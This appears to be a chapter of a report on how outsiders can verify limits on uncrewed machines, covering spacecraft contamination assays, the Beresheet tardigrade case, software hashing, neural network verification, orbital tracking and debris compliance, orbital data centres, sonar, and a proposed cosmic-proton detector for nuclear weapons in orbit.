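| Mars lander that looks for life | At most 30 spores on its surfaces, or an equivalent standard for the parts that handle samples |
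| Mission to Europa or Enceladus | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the ocean under the ice |

Some bacteria survive heat, drought and radiation as dormant spores, which the rules use as a proxy for microbes in general. In NASA's standard assay, a technician wipes a measured area with a sterile swab or cloth, shakes the microbes into a liquid, and heats the liquid to 80 °C for 15 minutes to kill most cells that are not spores. The technician then mixes the liquid with a nutrient gel, keeps it at about 32 °C for three days and counts the colonies that grow. If a quarter of the liquid from one square metre produces 20 colonies, the estimate is 80 spores per square metre, below the limit of 300.

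Counting the spores that grow from wipes of a lander is an indirect measure, because many microbes do not grow under the culture conditions and a wipe cannot reach the inside of a sealed part. Even wiping the whole lander could not confirm that it meets the limit of 30 spores. The operator instead shows that the lander meets the ordinary limit of 300,000, then treats it, usually with dry heat, by a method known to reduce living spores at least 10,000-fold. The final figure therefore depends on the count, a record of the treatment and the assumption that nothing contaminates the lander again before launch.

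### The undeclared animals on Beresheet

Beresheet, a lander from the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon on 11 April 2019. It carried a digital library from the Arch Mission Foundation, based in Los Angeles. Along with the library, it carried samples of human DNA and thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, hardy animals about a millimetre long, according to Scientific American's *Tardigrades Were Already on the Moon*. IFLScience's *Thousands of Microscopic Organisms May Have Survived Israel's Lunar Crash Landing* reported that some were sealed in the library's epoxy and others were on a piece of sticky tape one centimetre square.

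Mission officials had approved the library without knowing about the animals. Nova Spivack, the foundation's co-founder, had planned to send tardigrades and DNA on later missions but changed his mind a few weeks before he was due to deliver the library to SpaceIL. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," he later said, according to TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload*. He said space agencies dislike last-minute changes, so he decided to take the risk.

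The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Beresheet's payload because the spacecraft flew on a SpaceX rocket from Florida. A lawyer later obtained the decision through a freedom of information request and discussed it in Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*. SpaceIL disclosed its hazardous materials and its plan to land, send back pictures and take magnetic measurements. It described the mission as Category II under the planetary protection rules, which required only documentation. The FAA also planned to monitor SpaceIL before launch to verify its contamination controls. But the regulation in force listed only eight kinds of information, including the payload's size, weight, orbit, hazardous materials and intended operations, and none specifically covered living things.

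The FAA's payload review relies mostly on what applicants choose to state. *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)*, in The Space Review, explains that the FAA assumes payload owners provide accurate and complete information in good faith, and approves a payload unless the evidence, or a gap in it, raises a concern. Applicants must report later changes that matter, and anyone who knowingly conceals a material fact may face penalties. In the article's example, an applicant need not report that an engineer taped down a part to control its temperature, but must report that a scientist put biological material in the tape.

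SpaceIL could not declare the animals because its supplier had not told it about them. Category II missions did not require a microbial assay, and one would probably have missed the animals anyway, because the standard method detects bacterial spores, not animals sealed in epoxy. To find them, an inspector at the launch site would have had to know what to look for and cut into the library. Otherwise, someone would have had to watch the foundation make it.

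Applicants must now disclose more. The disclosures listed in the FAA's *Payload Reviews* include the payload's composition, any hosted payloads (other parties' items carried on board), and any encryption used to store or send data. The library would clearly be covered, but the FAA would still rely mainly on the applicant's word.

A review can also come too early. In August 2017, when the payload and trajectory of the first Falcon Heavy test flight were only generally defined, NASA gave its response on the flight, according to an account published by the National Academies. The rocket flew in February 2018.

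### Tying the examined machine to the launched one

After an examination, someone could still replace part or all of the machine. To guard against this, inspectors can put a tamper-evident seal on it or stay with it until launch, as the permanent teams in the Soviet plan could have done. Either method provides continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to the machine since the last check. But a seal can only reveal tampering that happens after the inspector applies it. If an inspector had sealed the lunar library on delivery to SpaceIL, the seal would have been intact at launch even though the tardigrades were already inside.

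The usual way to check that a machine carries the software that was examined is to compare hashes, which are short numbers computed from files. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different number. The verifier first examines the source code, the text that programmers write, and compiles it into the form that the machine runs. It then computes the hash of the compiled program and stores that hash where the operator cannot alter it. Shortly before launch, inspectors copy the program from the machine's memory, compute its hash and compare the two numbers. If the numbers match, the inspectors can be practically certain that the two programs are identical.

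Two different files can in principle have the same hash. An operator who writes the software could try to prepare a harmless program and a harmful one that share a hash, and show the verifier only the harmless one. With the hash function SHA-256, the best general attack known would need about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, attempts to find such a pair. With MD5, an older hash function that researchers broke in 2004, an ordinary computer can produce one quickly. The parties should therefore agree on the hash function as well as the hash.

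A matching hash shows only that the program is the one the examiners reviewed, including any errors they missed. The hash of Remote Agent's executive could have matched while the program still contained the deadlock. Examining the source code also does not rule out a doctored compiler, which, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984, can add a hidden function that appears nowhere in the source code. The verifier should therefore compile the program with tools it trusts and check that the result is identical, bit for bit, to the operator's version.

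The hash also does not cover the chips, or a second memory that the inspectors never saw. If the machine computes the hash itself, a tampered program can report the expected number, so the inspectors need to read the memory directly. Once the machine has left, they must rely on remote attestation, in which the machine supplies evidence of what it is running.

Operators also routinely change software in flight. In April 2024 NASA engineers repaired Voyager 1, then more than 24 billion km away, by moving some of its code to a different part of its memory. The Deep Space 1 team wrote a patch for Remote Agent, but the mission decided not to send it because it needed more testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

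Banning updates would keep the original hash valid, but the operator could then never correct a fault, including one in the replication counter. The machine could instead accept only updates that the verifier had examined and approved. In 1997 the Ames team needed six weeks just to model a small part of one program, but an operator with a failing spacecraft may have only hours. The second examination of Remote Agent took a weekend, but the examiners already knew that a fault existed and roughly what it involved.

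### Software that learns

Software that nobody wrote line by line, such as a neural network, is often the hardest to prove correct. A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers, called weights, come from training on examples. The verifier can identify the network by hashing its weights, but reading them reveals little about what the network will do.

Some properties of a network can still be proved. In a common design, each artificial neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, but n neurons can have up to 2^n patterns. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University verified properties of networks designed to help uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons, and so up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) patterns. No computer could check that many separately, so the researchers'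 method ruled out large groups of patterns at once. For some of the networks, it proved that they would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed.

The tools have improved greatly since then. By the sixth annual competition for neural network verifiers, in 2025, the test problems included image classifiers with millions of weights. However, a typical task was still quite narrow, such as proving that small changes to a particular image would not change the network's answer. Such a proof covers images close to the chosen one, not everything that a camera on the Moon might see.

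Vague rules add to the difficulty caused by size. They are a problem for any proof, but especially for one about a network, because even "another operator's satellite" is hard to define in terms of pixel brightness. "Never look for a way around the limit" would be harder still to define for a language model that reads arbitrary text and controls equipment.

If a network keeps learning after launch, its weights will change. They will no longer match the recorded hash, and any proof about the original network may no longer hold. The operator can freeze the weights to prevent this, but the machine will be less able to adapt to conditions its designers did not expect.

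For the lunar factory, the verifier could instead leave the learned parts unproven and keep them outside the verification zone that holds the replication counter. A neural network might then steer the digging arm and choose the ore, but the verifier would have to examine the wiring to confirm that the network could not start the copying equipment.

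## Observation from a distance

After launch, a verifier can still collect evidence without the operator's help if a sensor can detect the machine's radar echo, reflected sunlight, heat, sound or radio signals. States have tracked one another's satellites this way since the start of the space age, and companies now sell similar data. Remote observation works very well for some limits and hardly at all for others, and a more powerful sensor does not always help.

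### What each sensor can measure

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. A satellite 1,000 km away returns an echo after 6.7 milliseconds, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the satellite's speed towards or away from the radar. The strength of the echo is a rough guide to the satellite's size. If the strength rises and falls regularly, the satellite is probably tumbling, which usually means nobody is controlling which way it points.

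An analyst can use repeated measurements of a satellite's position to work out its orbit and predict where it will be next. If the satellite is somewhere else, it has probably fired its engine. Even small manoeuvres become noticeable after a while, because a satellite in a nearly circular orbit that changes its speed by Δv along its direction of travel drifts away from its predicted position at an average rate of about 3Δv. A change of 1 cm per second therefore moves it by 3 × 0.01 × 86,400, or about 2,600 metres, in a day. In low orbits, the upper atmosphere can cause prediction errors of a similar size, so a very small manoeuvre there may go unnoticed.

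Optical telescopes record reflected sunlight. They measure direction accurately, but a single observation does not give the distance. Infrared sensors detect heat, which indicates whether a machine is running and roughly how much power it uses. Radio receivers can detect a machine only when it transmits, but several of them together can locate the transmitter. Even if the operator has encrypted the messages, their frequency and timing may hint at the machine's purpose.

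Commercial companies have tracked Kosmos 2553, a Russian satellite that the United States suspects is linked to a nuclear weapon programme. In 2024 the American company Slingshot Aerospace noticed that the satellite's brightness had begun to vary, and by December LeoLabs, which runs a radar network, had high confidence that it was tumbling. Slingshot's later observations suggested that it had stabilised. The companies could therefore tell that a secretive military satellite was in trouble, but they could not tell from their measurements what was inside it.

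### How signals weaken with distance

A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. The power that returns to the receiver is

P_received = P G σ A / ((4π)² R⁴)

where P is the transmitted power, G is how strongly the antenna concentrates it, σ is the target's apparent size to the radar, A is the collecting area of the receiving antenna, and R is the range. Doubling the range makes the echo 16 times weaker. The Moon is 384 times farther away than a satellite at 1,000 km, so an echo from there is 384⁴, or about 22 billion, times weaker. If a radar could just detect a metal ball 10 cm across at 1,000 km, the ball would have to be nearly 15 km across for the same radar to detect it as easily at the Moon.

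Sunlight reflected by the machine, its heat and its radio transmissions travel only one way to the verifier, so they weaken with the square of the distance. A sunlit object at the Moon's distance looks about 147,000 times fainter than it would at 1,000 km. Radar signals weaken far more over the same range, which is why telescopes make many of the observations of objects in high orbits.

Larger antennas and longer observations can make up for some of the signal that radar loses over distance, if the verifier knows where to look. In 2016 NASA engineers used the 70-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, to send a beam just above the Moon's north pole, and listened for echoes with the 100-metre telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia. They found Chandrayaan-1, an Indian orbiter about 1.5 metres on each side that had been out of contact since 2009. Its orbit passed over the poles, so the engineers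 could aim at one spot and wait. Finding an undeclared machine in an unknown lunar orbit would be much harder.

To monitor a probe at the nearest star, a verifier would depend almost entirely on the probe's own transmissions. Voyager 1's transmitter uses only about 23 watts, but engineers can detect it from about 25 billion km away because the spacecraft points its dish at the Earth. The same signal from the nearest star would be about 2.6 million times weaker. A probe there would need a much stronger transmitter and would have to aim it at the verifier, so an operator who wanted to hide a violation could turn the dish away.

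### The rule on clearing old satellites from orbit

The best real case of outsiders checking a limit on uncrewed machines is the disposal of dead satellites. Dead satellites and spent rocket stages can collide and break up, so guidelines that the main space agencies first published together in 2002 ask operators to clear them from low orbit, below 2,000 km, within 25 years of the end of the mission. In 2023 the European Space Agency (ESA) adopted a five-year limit that binds only its own projects. Satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the ground, are about 36,000 km up. Air drag can't bring them down from that height, so operators must move them to a higher "graveyard" orbit.

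In its tenth Space Environment Report, ESA (2026) assesses compliance mainly from tracking data. Its analysts take orbits from American and Russian catalogues and look for manoeuvres. When a satellite in low orbit has not manoeuvred for at least a calendar year, they treat its mission as over, so the latest figures for these satellites stop at 2024. If a satellite has never manoeuvred, they estimate how long its mission lasted from the missions of similar satellites that have manoeuvred.

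The analysts then study the object's longest period without manoeuvres to estimate how strongly air drag affects it, and calculate when it will re-enter the atmosphere. Drag varies because the Sun heats and expands the upper atmosphere by different amounts over a cycle of about 11 years. For objects likely to stay in orbit for 5 to 50 years, ESA therefore repeats the calculation with different starting points in the cycle. For circular orbits, it compares the median result with the limit.

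ESA prefers this method to asking the owners, partly because some might not answer. But it uses design data when tracking alone cannot establish the effect of drag.

The table gives the lowest and highest yearly shares for roughly the past decade. It leaves out objects in low orbits that would have re-entered in time without any action.

| Objects | Tried to comply | Succeeded | Succeeded under a 5-year limit |
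|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit | 20–85% | 5–85% | 5–65% |
| Rocket stages in low orbit | 50–95% | 45–90% | 30–80% |
| Satellites near geostationary orbit | 85–100% | 70–90% | Does not apply |

Compliance in low orbit has generally risen, but it is much lower among heavy satellites. Among satellites whose missions have ended since 2020, including those that needed no action to comply, about 99% of those up to 10 kg meet the 25-year limit, compared with only 57% of those over 1,000 kg. Under the five-year limit, the figures fall to about 92% and 40%.

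High compliance can result from low orbits rather than careful operators. Many large constellations, groups of satellites that work together, fly so low that almost 90% of their satellites naturally meet the 25-year limit on how long they stay up. Such a satellite would comply even if it failed on its first day. It still counts as compliant, but the reason would matter to a verifier who wanted to know whether the operator could be trusted with a harder limit.

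Near geostationary orbit, the rule requires a nearly circular orbit whose lowest point is at least

235 + 1,000 × C × A/m

kilometres above the geostationary altitude, or another orbit that will stay clear of the region for 100 years. C describes how strongly sunlight pushes on the satellite, and A/m is its area in square metres divided by its mass in kilograms. With C = 1.5 and A/m = 0.02, the satellite must climb 265 km. Outsiders can measure the climb directly, and they can also tell which satellites still hold their positions. Of the 1,869 satellites that ESA classified near this orbit in 2025, 581 were under control.

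The same guidelines ask operators to empty fuel tanks and discharge batteries so that a dead satellite does not explode. ESA does not assess whether they do, because venting fuel can look the same as an ordinary orbit correction. A manoeuvre to avoid a collision can also look like routine steering, because tracking shows how a satellite moves but not why.

The disposal rule is unusually easy to check because its limit concerns position and time, the objects are hard to hide, and a verifier loses little by waiting a year before judging. Even so, many of the verdicts are forecasts, and ESA has revised them from one edition to the next. The report is good evidence that outsiders can measure compliance, but ESA deliberately leaves out who owns each object, so it does not accuse particular operators of violations or test how they would respond.

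Counting objects in orbit is harder than tracking them. ESA records more than 4,000 new satellites in 2025, which analysts could match to launches. But when better sensors reveal an object that was already in orbit, analysts usually cannot trace it to a source, so they list it as "unidentified". A satellite that another satellite built in orbit might first appear in the same category, among pieces of debris. Networks other than the American one found most of the fragments from the 2025 break-ups, so a verifier who relied on a single catalogue would miss some objects.

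### How often a verifier must look

A few observations a month might be enough to verify a satellite's disposal, but a rule against approaching another satellite needs far more frequent ones. In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) propose that China, Russia and the United States agree on keep-out zones around their high-altitude satellites, some of which help to control nuclear weapons.

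In one analysis, an attacker waits on the edge of a zone one degree wide in geostationary orbit, about 720 km from its target. Reaching the target in less than about an hour would take a prohibitive amount of fuel. Reaching it in two or three hours would require a total speed change of only about 0.2 km per second, and medium and large satellites can typically change speed by a total of 1 to 4 km per second over their working lives. A verifier who checked the zone every three hours might therefore see the attacker outside it at one check and beside the target at the next.

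The three states' tracking systems are largely secret, so the Carnegie assessment relies on open sources available in October 2021. A telescope on the ground can cover at most 45% of the geostationary ring, so a state needs at least three sites around the world to cover all of it. Ordinary telescopes can't see satellites in daylight, which lasts 12 hours a day on average. Newer infrared telescopes can, but not when the satellites appear close to the Sun or are behind cloud.

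A sensor in low orbit avoids the weather and comes within view of every geostationary satellite about once every 90 minutes, but it still cannot look too close to the Sun. Canada's NEOSSat cannot look within 45 degrees of it, so it loses sight of each geostationary satellite for about six hours a day, a gap that an attacker can predict and use.

Of the three states, Russia has access to the most extensive network of optical telescopes, with military sites in the North Caucasus, the Altai Republic and Tajikistan. It also has many large radio telescopes, which work in any weather but detect only satellites that transmit. China has improved its coverage through partnerships with Chile, Mexico and South Africa and by building a radio telescope in Argentina. Acton and colleagues could not establish whether China's radars can observe high orbits. Commercial telescope networks already rivalled those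 of governments.

The United States had at least three radars that could reach high orbits, in the Marshall Islands, Massachusetts and Norway. If each covered 60 degrees either side of the vertical, they left a gap between 70 and 110 degrees east, roughly from India to Vietnam. About 30 of the three states' 100 geostationary satellites were in that gap. The United States has since been building new deep-space radars, starting with one in Western Australia that should cover most or all of the gap.

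A radar beam covers only a fraction of a degree, and a measurement at this height can take minutes, so radar works well for confirming that a known satellite has not moved but poorly for searching the whole ring. Enforcing keep-out zones therefore seems to require a mixture of sensors, including some in high orbits, where the Sun blinds them at different times.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies plan to put computers for artificial intelligence into orbit, where sunlight is nearly continuous. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), SpaceX has applied for permission to launch one million data-centre satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) forecasts that orbital data centres will provide little of the world's computing power before 2030, but possibly much of the computing power added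 during the 2030s. If states ever limit how much computing power an operator may run, they will need a way to check these satellites.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centres on the ground that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that infrared images may show that a data centre is in use, since its temperature tends to stay steady through the day, but that satellite data is unlikely to distinguish AI work from other computing.

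A data centre in orbit has no ordinary buildings to hide among, and its power supply is on the outside. A satellite that uses 1 megawatt needs about 2,450 square metres of solar panels if they convert 30% of sunlight into electricity. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the satellite can only get rid of by radiating it. Each square metre of surface at absolute temperature T gives off

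εσT⁴

watts, where ε is close to 0.9 for a good radiator and σ is here a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 60 °C, a flat panel that radiates from both sides emits about 1,260 watts per square metre, so 1 megawatt needs about 800 square metres, ignoring any heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Brookings cites a calculation of 2.15 million square feet of radiators for a single orbital data centre. As one square panel, that would measure about 450 metres on each side.

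The satellite's mass would be a much worse guide to its power than its radiator area. The International Space Station sheds 70 kilowatts of heat with about 7 tonnes of radiators (World Economic Forum, 2026), so the same hardware for 1 megawatt would weigh roughly 100 tonnes. Forethought thinks lighter panels could shed between 170 and 360 watts per kilogram, which would reduce this to about 3 to 6 tonnes. The radiator area needed for a given power varies much less than the mass, because it depends mainly on temperature.

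A verifier could estimate how much power a satellite uses from its solar panels and the heat it gives off, then work out a rough upper limit on its computing. A large communications satellite might have similar panels, but it sends out part of its power as radio waves instead of turning it all into heat. Neither measurement would reveal which programs the computers run. Newer chips also do more calculations with the same power, so a cap in watts would allow more computing over time.

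A cap on total computing would also be harder to check if the operator spread the computing over thousands of small satellites. The verifier would have to count them, estimate the power of each, and work out which ones operate together. If they exchange data by laser, radio receivers on the ground will not pick up the traffic. The Lowy Institute recommends that operators publish the number of satellites, their orbits, their ability to manoeuvre and when they will leave orbit. Most of this information could be checked by independent tracking.

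### Listening for underwater vehicles

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so a verifier who wants to find an underwater vehicle mostly has to listen. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of engines, pumps and propellers. A propeller with five blades that turns twice a second tends to produce a tone at 10 hertz. The verifier can use several listening stations to estimate where the sound comes from, and recordings of known vessels to help identify the type. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can also find a silent object. But the pulse has to travel both ways, like a radar's, and it reveals to the operator that somebody is searching.

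Low-frequency sound travels far underwater. At 10,000 hertz, seawater absorbs about 1 decibel per kilometre, which over 100 km leaves one ten-billionth of the sound's power. At 100 hertz, it absorbs less than a tenth of the power over the same distance. The network that monitors the nuclear test ban has 11 stations for detecting underwater explosions. In November 2017, two of them recorded a sound linked to the loss of the Argentine submarine ARA San Juan, thousands of kilometres away.

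Explosions and implosions are very loud, but a small electric vehicle can be very quiet. If sound spreads equally in all directions, a vehicle that emits one ten-thousandth of another's sound power is detectable at only one hundredth of the distance. Underwater gliders are even quieter most of the time because they move by changing their buoyancy, without a propeller. A vehicle resting on the seabed with its machinery off makes no sound.

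Underwater microphones can miss a vehicle because ships, waves and animals add background noise, and layers of water at different temperatures bend sound away from some places. Failing to hear a vehicle is therefore weak evidence that it has stayed out of a forbidden area. Listening works better at a narrow strait, where the vehicle has to pass close to the microphones, than across an open ocean. It could show that noisy vehicles crossed a line, and might show how many, but not what they carried.

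### Traces of machines that copy themselves

Researchers have considered how to find out whether self-replicating probes have ever visited the solar system. In 2025 Ellery argued that such probes would be a rational way to explore the galaxy and would seek out places with plenty of metal. He thinks mining on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from natural processes, and that the Moon would be a better manufacturing base and so a better place to search.

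A probe could have used local material to build nuclear reactors on the Moon, perhaps similar to Magnox, an early British type that ran on natural uranium. Ellery suggests that these reactors would have left unusual ratios of thorium-232 to the fission products neodymium-144 or barium-137 in the ground. More speculatively, he proposes that a probe might have buried a gift there, such as a machine that can build other machines, in exchange for what it took.

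Traces of fission can last for billions of years. In 1972 French scientists noticed that uranium ore from Oklo, in Gabon, contained slightly less uranium-235 than normal, and concluded that a nuclear reaction had taken place there about two billion years ago. That reaction was natural, so an investigator who found similar traces on the Moon would have to rule out natural causes before concluding that a machine had been there.

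Even a convincing trace would usually show only that machines had been present, not that they had broken a limit. The amount of fission indicates the total energy the reactors produced, so a thousand machines running for a year could leave much the same record as one running for a thousand years. The verifier would also need to know who sent the machines, how many arrived and what limit they were under. Under a complete ban on entering a place, however, any presence would be a violation. In either case, the verifier would probably find such traces long after anyone could have stopped the copying.

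A verifier could learn much more about the lunar factory by watching it as it grew. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph the Moon's surface at about half a metre per pixel, so a machine 3 metres across would be about six pixels wide. The verifier could also look for heat during the lunar night, when the ground cools to roughly 100 kelvins and a machine at 300 kelvins would give off about 81 times as much heat per square metre as the ground.

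With frequent pictures from the beginning, analysts might see the first machine become three and then nine, and work out each machine's age and which machine built it. A later count could not show either. Tracking the machines this way would become very difficult after nine rounds, with 19,683 on the surface. It would be impossible for any that worked underground, so an operator who wanted to cheat would have a good reason to start by digging.

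### Which limits an outsider can check

Limits on where a machine can go are the easiest to check from outside, at least in Earth orbit. The disposal figures show this for thousands of objects, although checking a keep-out zone requires much faster observation than checking a 25-year disposal deadline. Under the sea, such limits may be impossible to check without the operator's cooperation.

A verifier can check a limit on the number of machines from a distance if the machines are large enough to detect, stay in the open and started from a known number. To check a cap on rounds of copying, the verifier would also have to watch continuously from the first round.

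Observation can show some of what a machine did, such as whether one satellite moved towards another, but not whether it did so to attack, inspect or avoid something else. Rules about movements are therefore easier to check than rules about purposes.

Most cargo cannot be detected from a distance unless it gives off something measurable, such as radiation or heat. In the 1980s NASA's Solar Maximum Mission, a satellite built to study the Sun, detected gamma rays from the reactors of Soviet radar satellites. A nuclear warhead in storage gives off far less radiation than a running reactor, so a verifier would have to bring a detector very close to it. An observer may be able to tell from a satellite's power and heat that it carries large computers, but not what they are for.

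Limits on decisions remain the hardest to check from outside, whatever the sensor.

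## Close inspection by another spacecraft

Commercial trackers could tell that Kosmos 2553 was tumbling, but not what it carried. To find out, a verifier would probably need an inspector satellite, a spacecraft that flies close to another to examine it. Several states can already make such approaches, though none has publicly used one to look for a nuclear weapon. The most detailed public proposal is by Areg Danagoulian, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, Danagoulian (2025) calculates that a small detector could find a hidden warhead from 4 km away in about a week. Nature published a version of the study in July 2026.

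### The suspicion about Kosmos 2553

Russia launched Kosmos 2553 in February 2022 and describes it as part of a radar system. The United States suspects that Russia is using the satellite to test components for a nuclear weapon that would destroy other satellites, but does not claim that Kosmos 2553 is itself a weapon. President Putin has denied that Russia is developing such a weapon. Scientific American's *Detecting hidden nuclear weapons in space may be possible using cosmic rays* reports that the satellite is now believed to be dead and dates the loss of control to April 2025, several months after trackers first saw signs of tumbling.

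The satellite's orbit is one reason for suspicion. It is about 2,000 km up, where few operators put satellites because natural radiation damages electronics. *MIT researcher proposes a way to detect nuclear weapons in space* (MIT, 2026) reports Danagoulian's argument that this is probably the best place for a nuclear explosion to fill the Earth's magnetic field with trapped electrons. These electrons would go on damaging satellites long after the blast. The American test Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton explosion 400 km above the Pacific in July 1962, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*.

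### Inspectors that were also weapons

The US Air Force tried to inspect satellites in the mid-1960s with Program 437AP, which used a camera on a Thor rocket to photograph a target in passing without entering orbit. The Space Review's *Dark territory* counts three test flights, one of them successful. On the Pacific island where it launched these flights, the Air Force also kept similar rockets with nuclear warheads for destroying satellites, and crews could replace the warhead with the camera. In 1966 American officials vetoed a plan to photograph a Soviet satellite because they thought the launch would be too provocative.

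Program 922 was a more ambitious project. According to Porteous, its planners considered fitting non-nuclear interceptors with detectors for nuclear material, but the programme lost its funding during the Vietnam War and never flew a test mission. Danagoulian also blames immature technology. *Program 922*, an entry on the spaceflight history site Astronautix, describes the same project as an anti-satellite weapon with an explosive warhead. Both descriptions could be right, because inspecting a satellite usually requires getting close enough to destroy it.

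American officials knew this. In 1972 the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the country's spy satellites, considered an inspection programme, and a memo discussed "inspection" together with "negation", meaning the destruction or disabling of a satellite. According to The Space Review, one reason the memo gave for a demonstration flight was that it might convince the Soviet Union that the United States had a working weapon. The office did not take on the mission. By 1973 it could photograph other satellites from hundreds of kilometres away, which was much less threatening but could not reveal what was inside them.

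In the 1980s Canada studied PAXSAT A, a satellite that would inspect others in orbit on behalf of a group of treaty members instead of one superpower. The aim was to judge from a satellite's design whether it could be a weapon. A companion concept, PAXSAT B, would have observed military forces on the ground. Neither got beyond the study stage. Large fuel tanks or an unusual telescope might reveal what a satellite can do, but a warhead in a closed compartment need not change the satellite's appearance.

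### How trapped protons could reveal a warhead

A warhead gives off a little radiation, and Porteous proposed in her undergraduate thesis that an inspector could measure it from close by. But Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) explains that the natural radiation in space easily drowns out such a faint signal. Danagoulian proposes using that natural radiation as a probe.

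Cosmic rays that hit the upper atmosphere knock out neutrons, and some of these fly upwards and decay into protons and electrons. The Earth's magnetic field traps many of these particles in the inner Van Allen belt. The fastest protons are most common above the magnetic equator at altitudes of about 1,800 to 3,700 km, so Kosmos 2553 passes through them on every orbit.

Danagoulian assumes that a thermonuclear weapon has a heavy uranium casing. A fast proton that hits uranium releases a burst of neutrons, a process called spallation. For a thick block of uranium, the average number of neutrons per proton is about

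50 × (E − 0.12)

where E is the proton's energy in billions of electronvolts and is at least 0.2. A proton with an energy of 1 on this scale therefore releases about 44 neutrons, and one with an energy of 0.2 releases about four. Danagoulian combined this formula with a standard model of the protons along the satellite's orbit, and assumed a weapon measuring 50 by 20 cm. The result was 9.1 × 10^10 neutrons in about six hours, or roughly 4 million a second on average.

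The inspector has to distinguish these neutrons from many other particles. Its detector would have two flat panels 10 cm apart, each with 900 pixels about 1 cm wide. Each pixel contains a plastic that flashes when a neutron knocks a proton loose. Protons from the belt also make the plastic flash, so thin plates of synthetic diamond cover it above and below. Charged particles produce a signal in the diamond, but most neutrons don't, so the electronics discard any flash that coincides with a diamond signal.

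Protons can also knock neutrons out of the diamond. To exclude these neutrons, each signal from the diamond blocks a square of 13 by 13 pixels for 1.5 billionths of a second. At the peak, nearly a million charged particles hit every square centimetre each second, so a given pixel is blocked about 23% of the time.

Together, the two panels show which direction a neutron came from. Suppose a neutron with an energy of 2 million electronvolts arrives from directly above and gives a quarter of its energy to a proton in the upper panel. The collision deflects the neutron by 30 degrees, so it should hit the lower panel 5.8 cm to one side, about 7 billionths of a second later. The detector measures the energy, position and time, and the computer rejects the neutron if these measurements are not consistent with arrival from above. While flying below the suspect satellite, the inspector would use this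 check to exclude neutrons rising from the Earth's atmosphere.

In the simulations, the direction test kept 87% of the genuine neutrons that hit both panels. But most neutrons either pass through without colliding or collide once and then miss the lower panel, so only 0.54% of those that reach the detector are counted.

### A week at four kilometres

The average number of neutrons that the inspector counts in t hours is

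c = (Y / 6) × t × 0.3² / (4πd²) × ε × L

Here Y is the 9.1 × 10^10 neutrons released in six hours, d is the distance in metres, ε is the 0.54% efficiency and L is the 77% live time. The neutrons spread out in all directions, so a fraction 0.3² / (4πd²) of them passes through a detector 30 cm square.

At 4,000 metres, the weapon releases about 15 billion neutrons an hour, of which fewer than seven reach the detector. After the losses from efficiency and dead time, the inspector counts 0.028 an hour, or one every 35 hours. The counts come at random, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−c). An average of five gives a chance of 99.3%, and takes

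5 / 0.0282 ≈ 177 hours

or about 7.4 days. Danagoulian gives 7.2 days. The supplement to the Nature version, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with cosmic protons* (2026), uses the same 7.2 days and the same average of five neutrons. The small difference may come from rounding. Nature Asia's *A method for detecting nuclear weapons in space* (2026) also gives a distance of 4 km and a time of around a week, and calls the work a modelling study.

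Ten detectors at the same distance would cut the time to about 18 hours by this formula, though the preprint gives 15 hours. At 1 km the signal is 16 times stronger, so one detector would need 11 hours and ten would need just over one hour. MIT reports about one hour at 1 km without mentioning that this requires ten detectors.

To make the one-hour measurement, the inspector has to match the suspect satellite's orbit and travel with it. The preprint misleadingly describes the measurement as a single flyby. Ten detectors passing the weapon in a straight line at a distance of 1 km would have to move slower than about 0.8 metres per second relative to it to count five neutrons, but satellites whose orbits cross often pass each other at several kilometres per second.

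The Nature supplement shows how the inspector could do this with little fuel. The lowest point of its orbit would be 4 km below the suspect's orbit, and the highest point 4 km above. Both spacecraft would take 127 minutes to orbit the Earth. Relative to the suspect, the inspector would move in a loop, passing 4 km below it, 8 km ahead, 4 km above and 8 km behind.

The estimate of about a week looks optimistic for this path. It counts neutrons from both equator crossings in each orbit, all at a distance of 4 km, but the inspector is directly below the suspect only once per orbit. A single inspector might need closer to two weeks, unless a second inspector covered the other crossing, as the supplement suggests. Alternatively, the inspector could follow a few kilometres behind in the same orbit. Neutrons from the suspect would then arrive from the side. Danagoulian expects the detector to distinguish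 them from neutrons coming up from below, but his simulations concentrate on an inspector underneath.

### What a few neutrons would prove

The Nature supplement puts the chance of a false alarm during the inspection below 1.1%. In the simulation behind this figure, none of 1.68 billion atmospheric neutrons passed the direction test. About 18 million would reach the real detector in 7.2 days, so an error rate of one in 1.68 billion would produce an average of 0.011 false counts. But the absence of errors in the simulation does not prove that the rate is this low. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be up to three times as high, which would make the chance of a false alarm about 3%.

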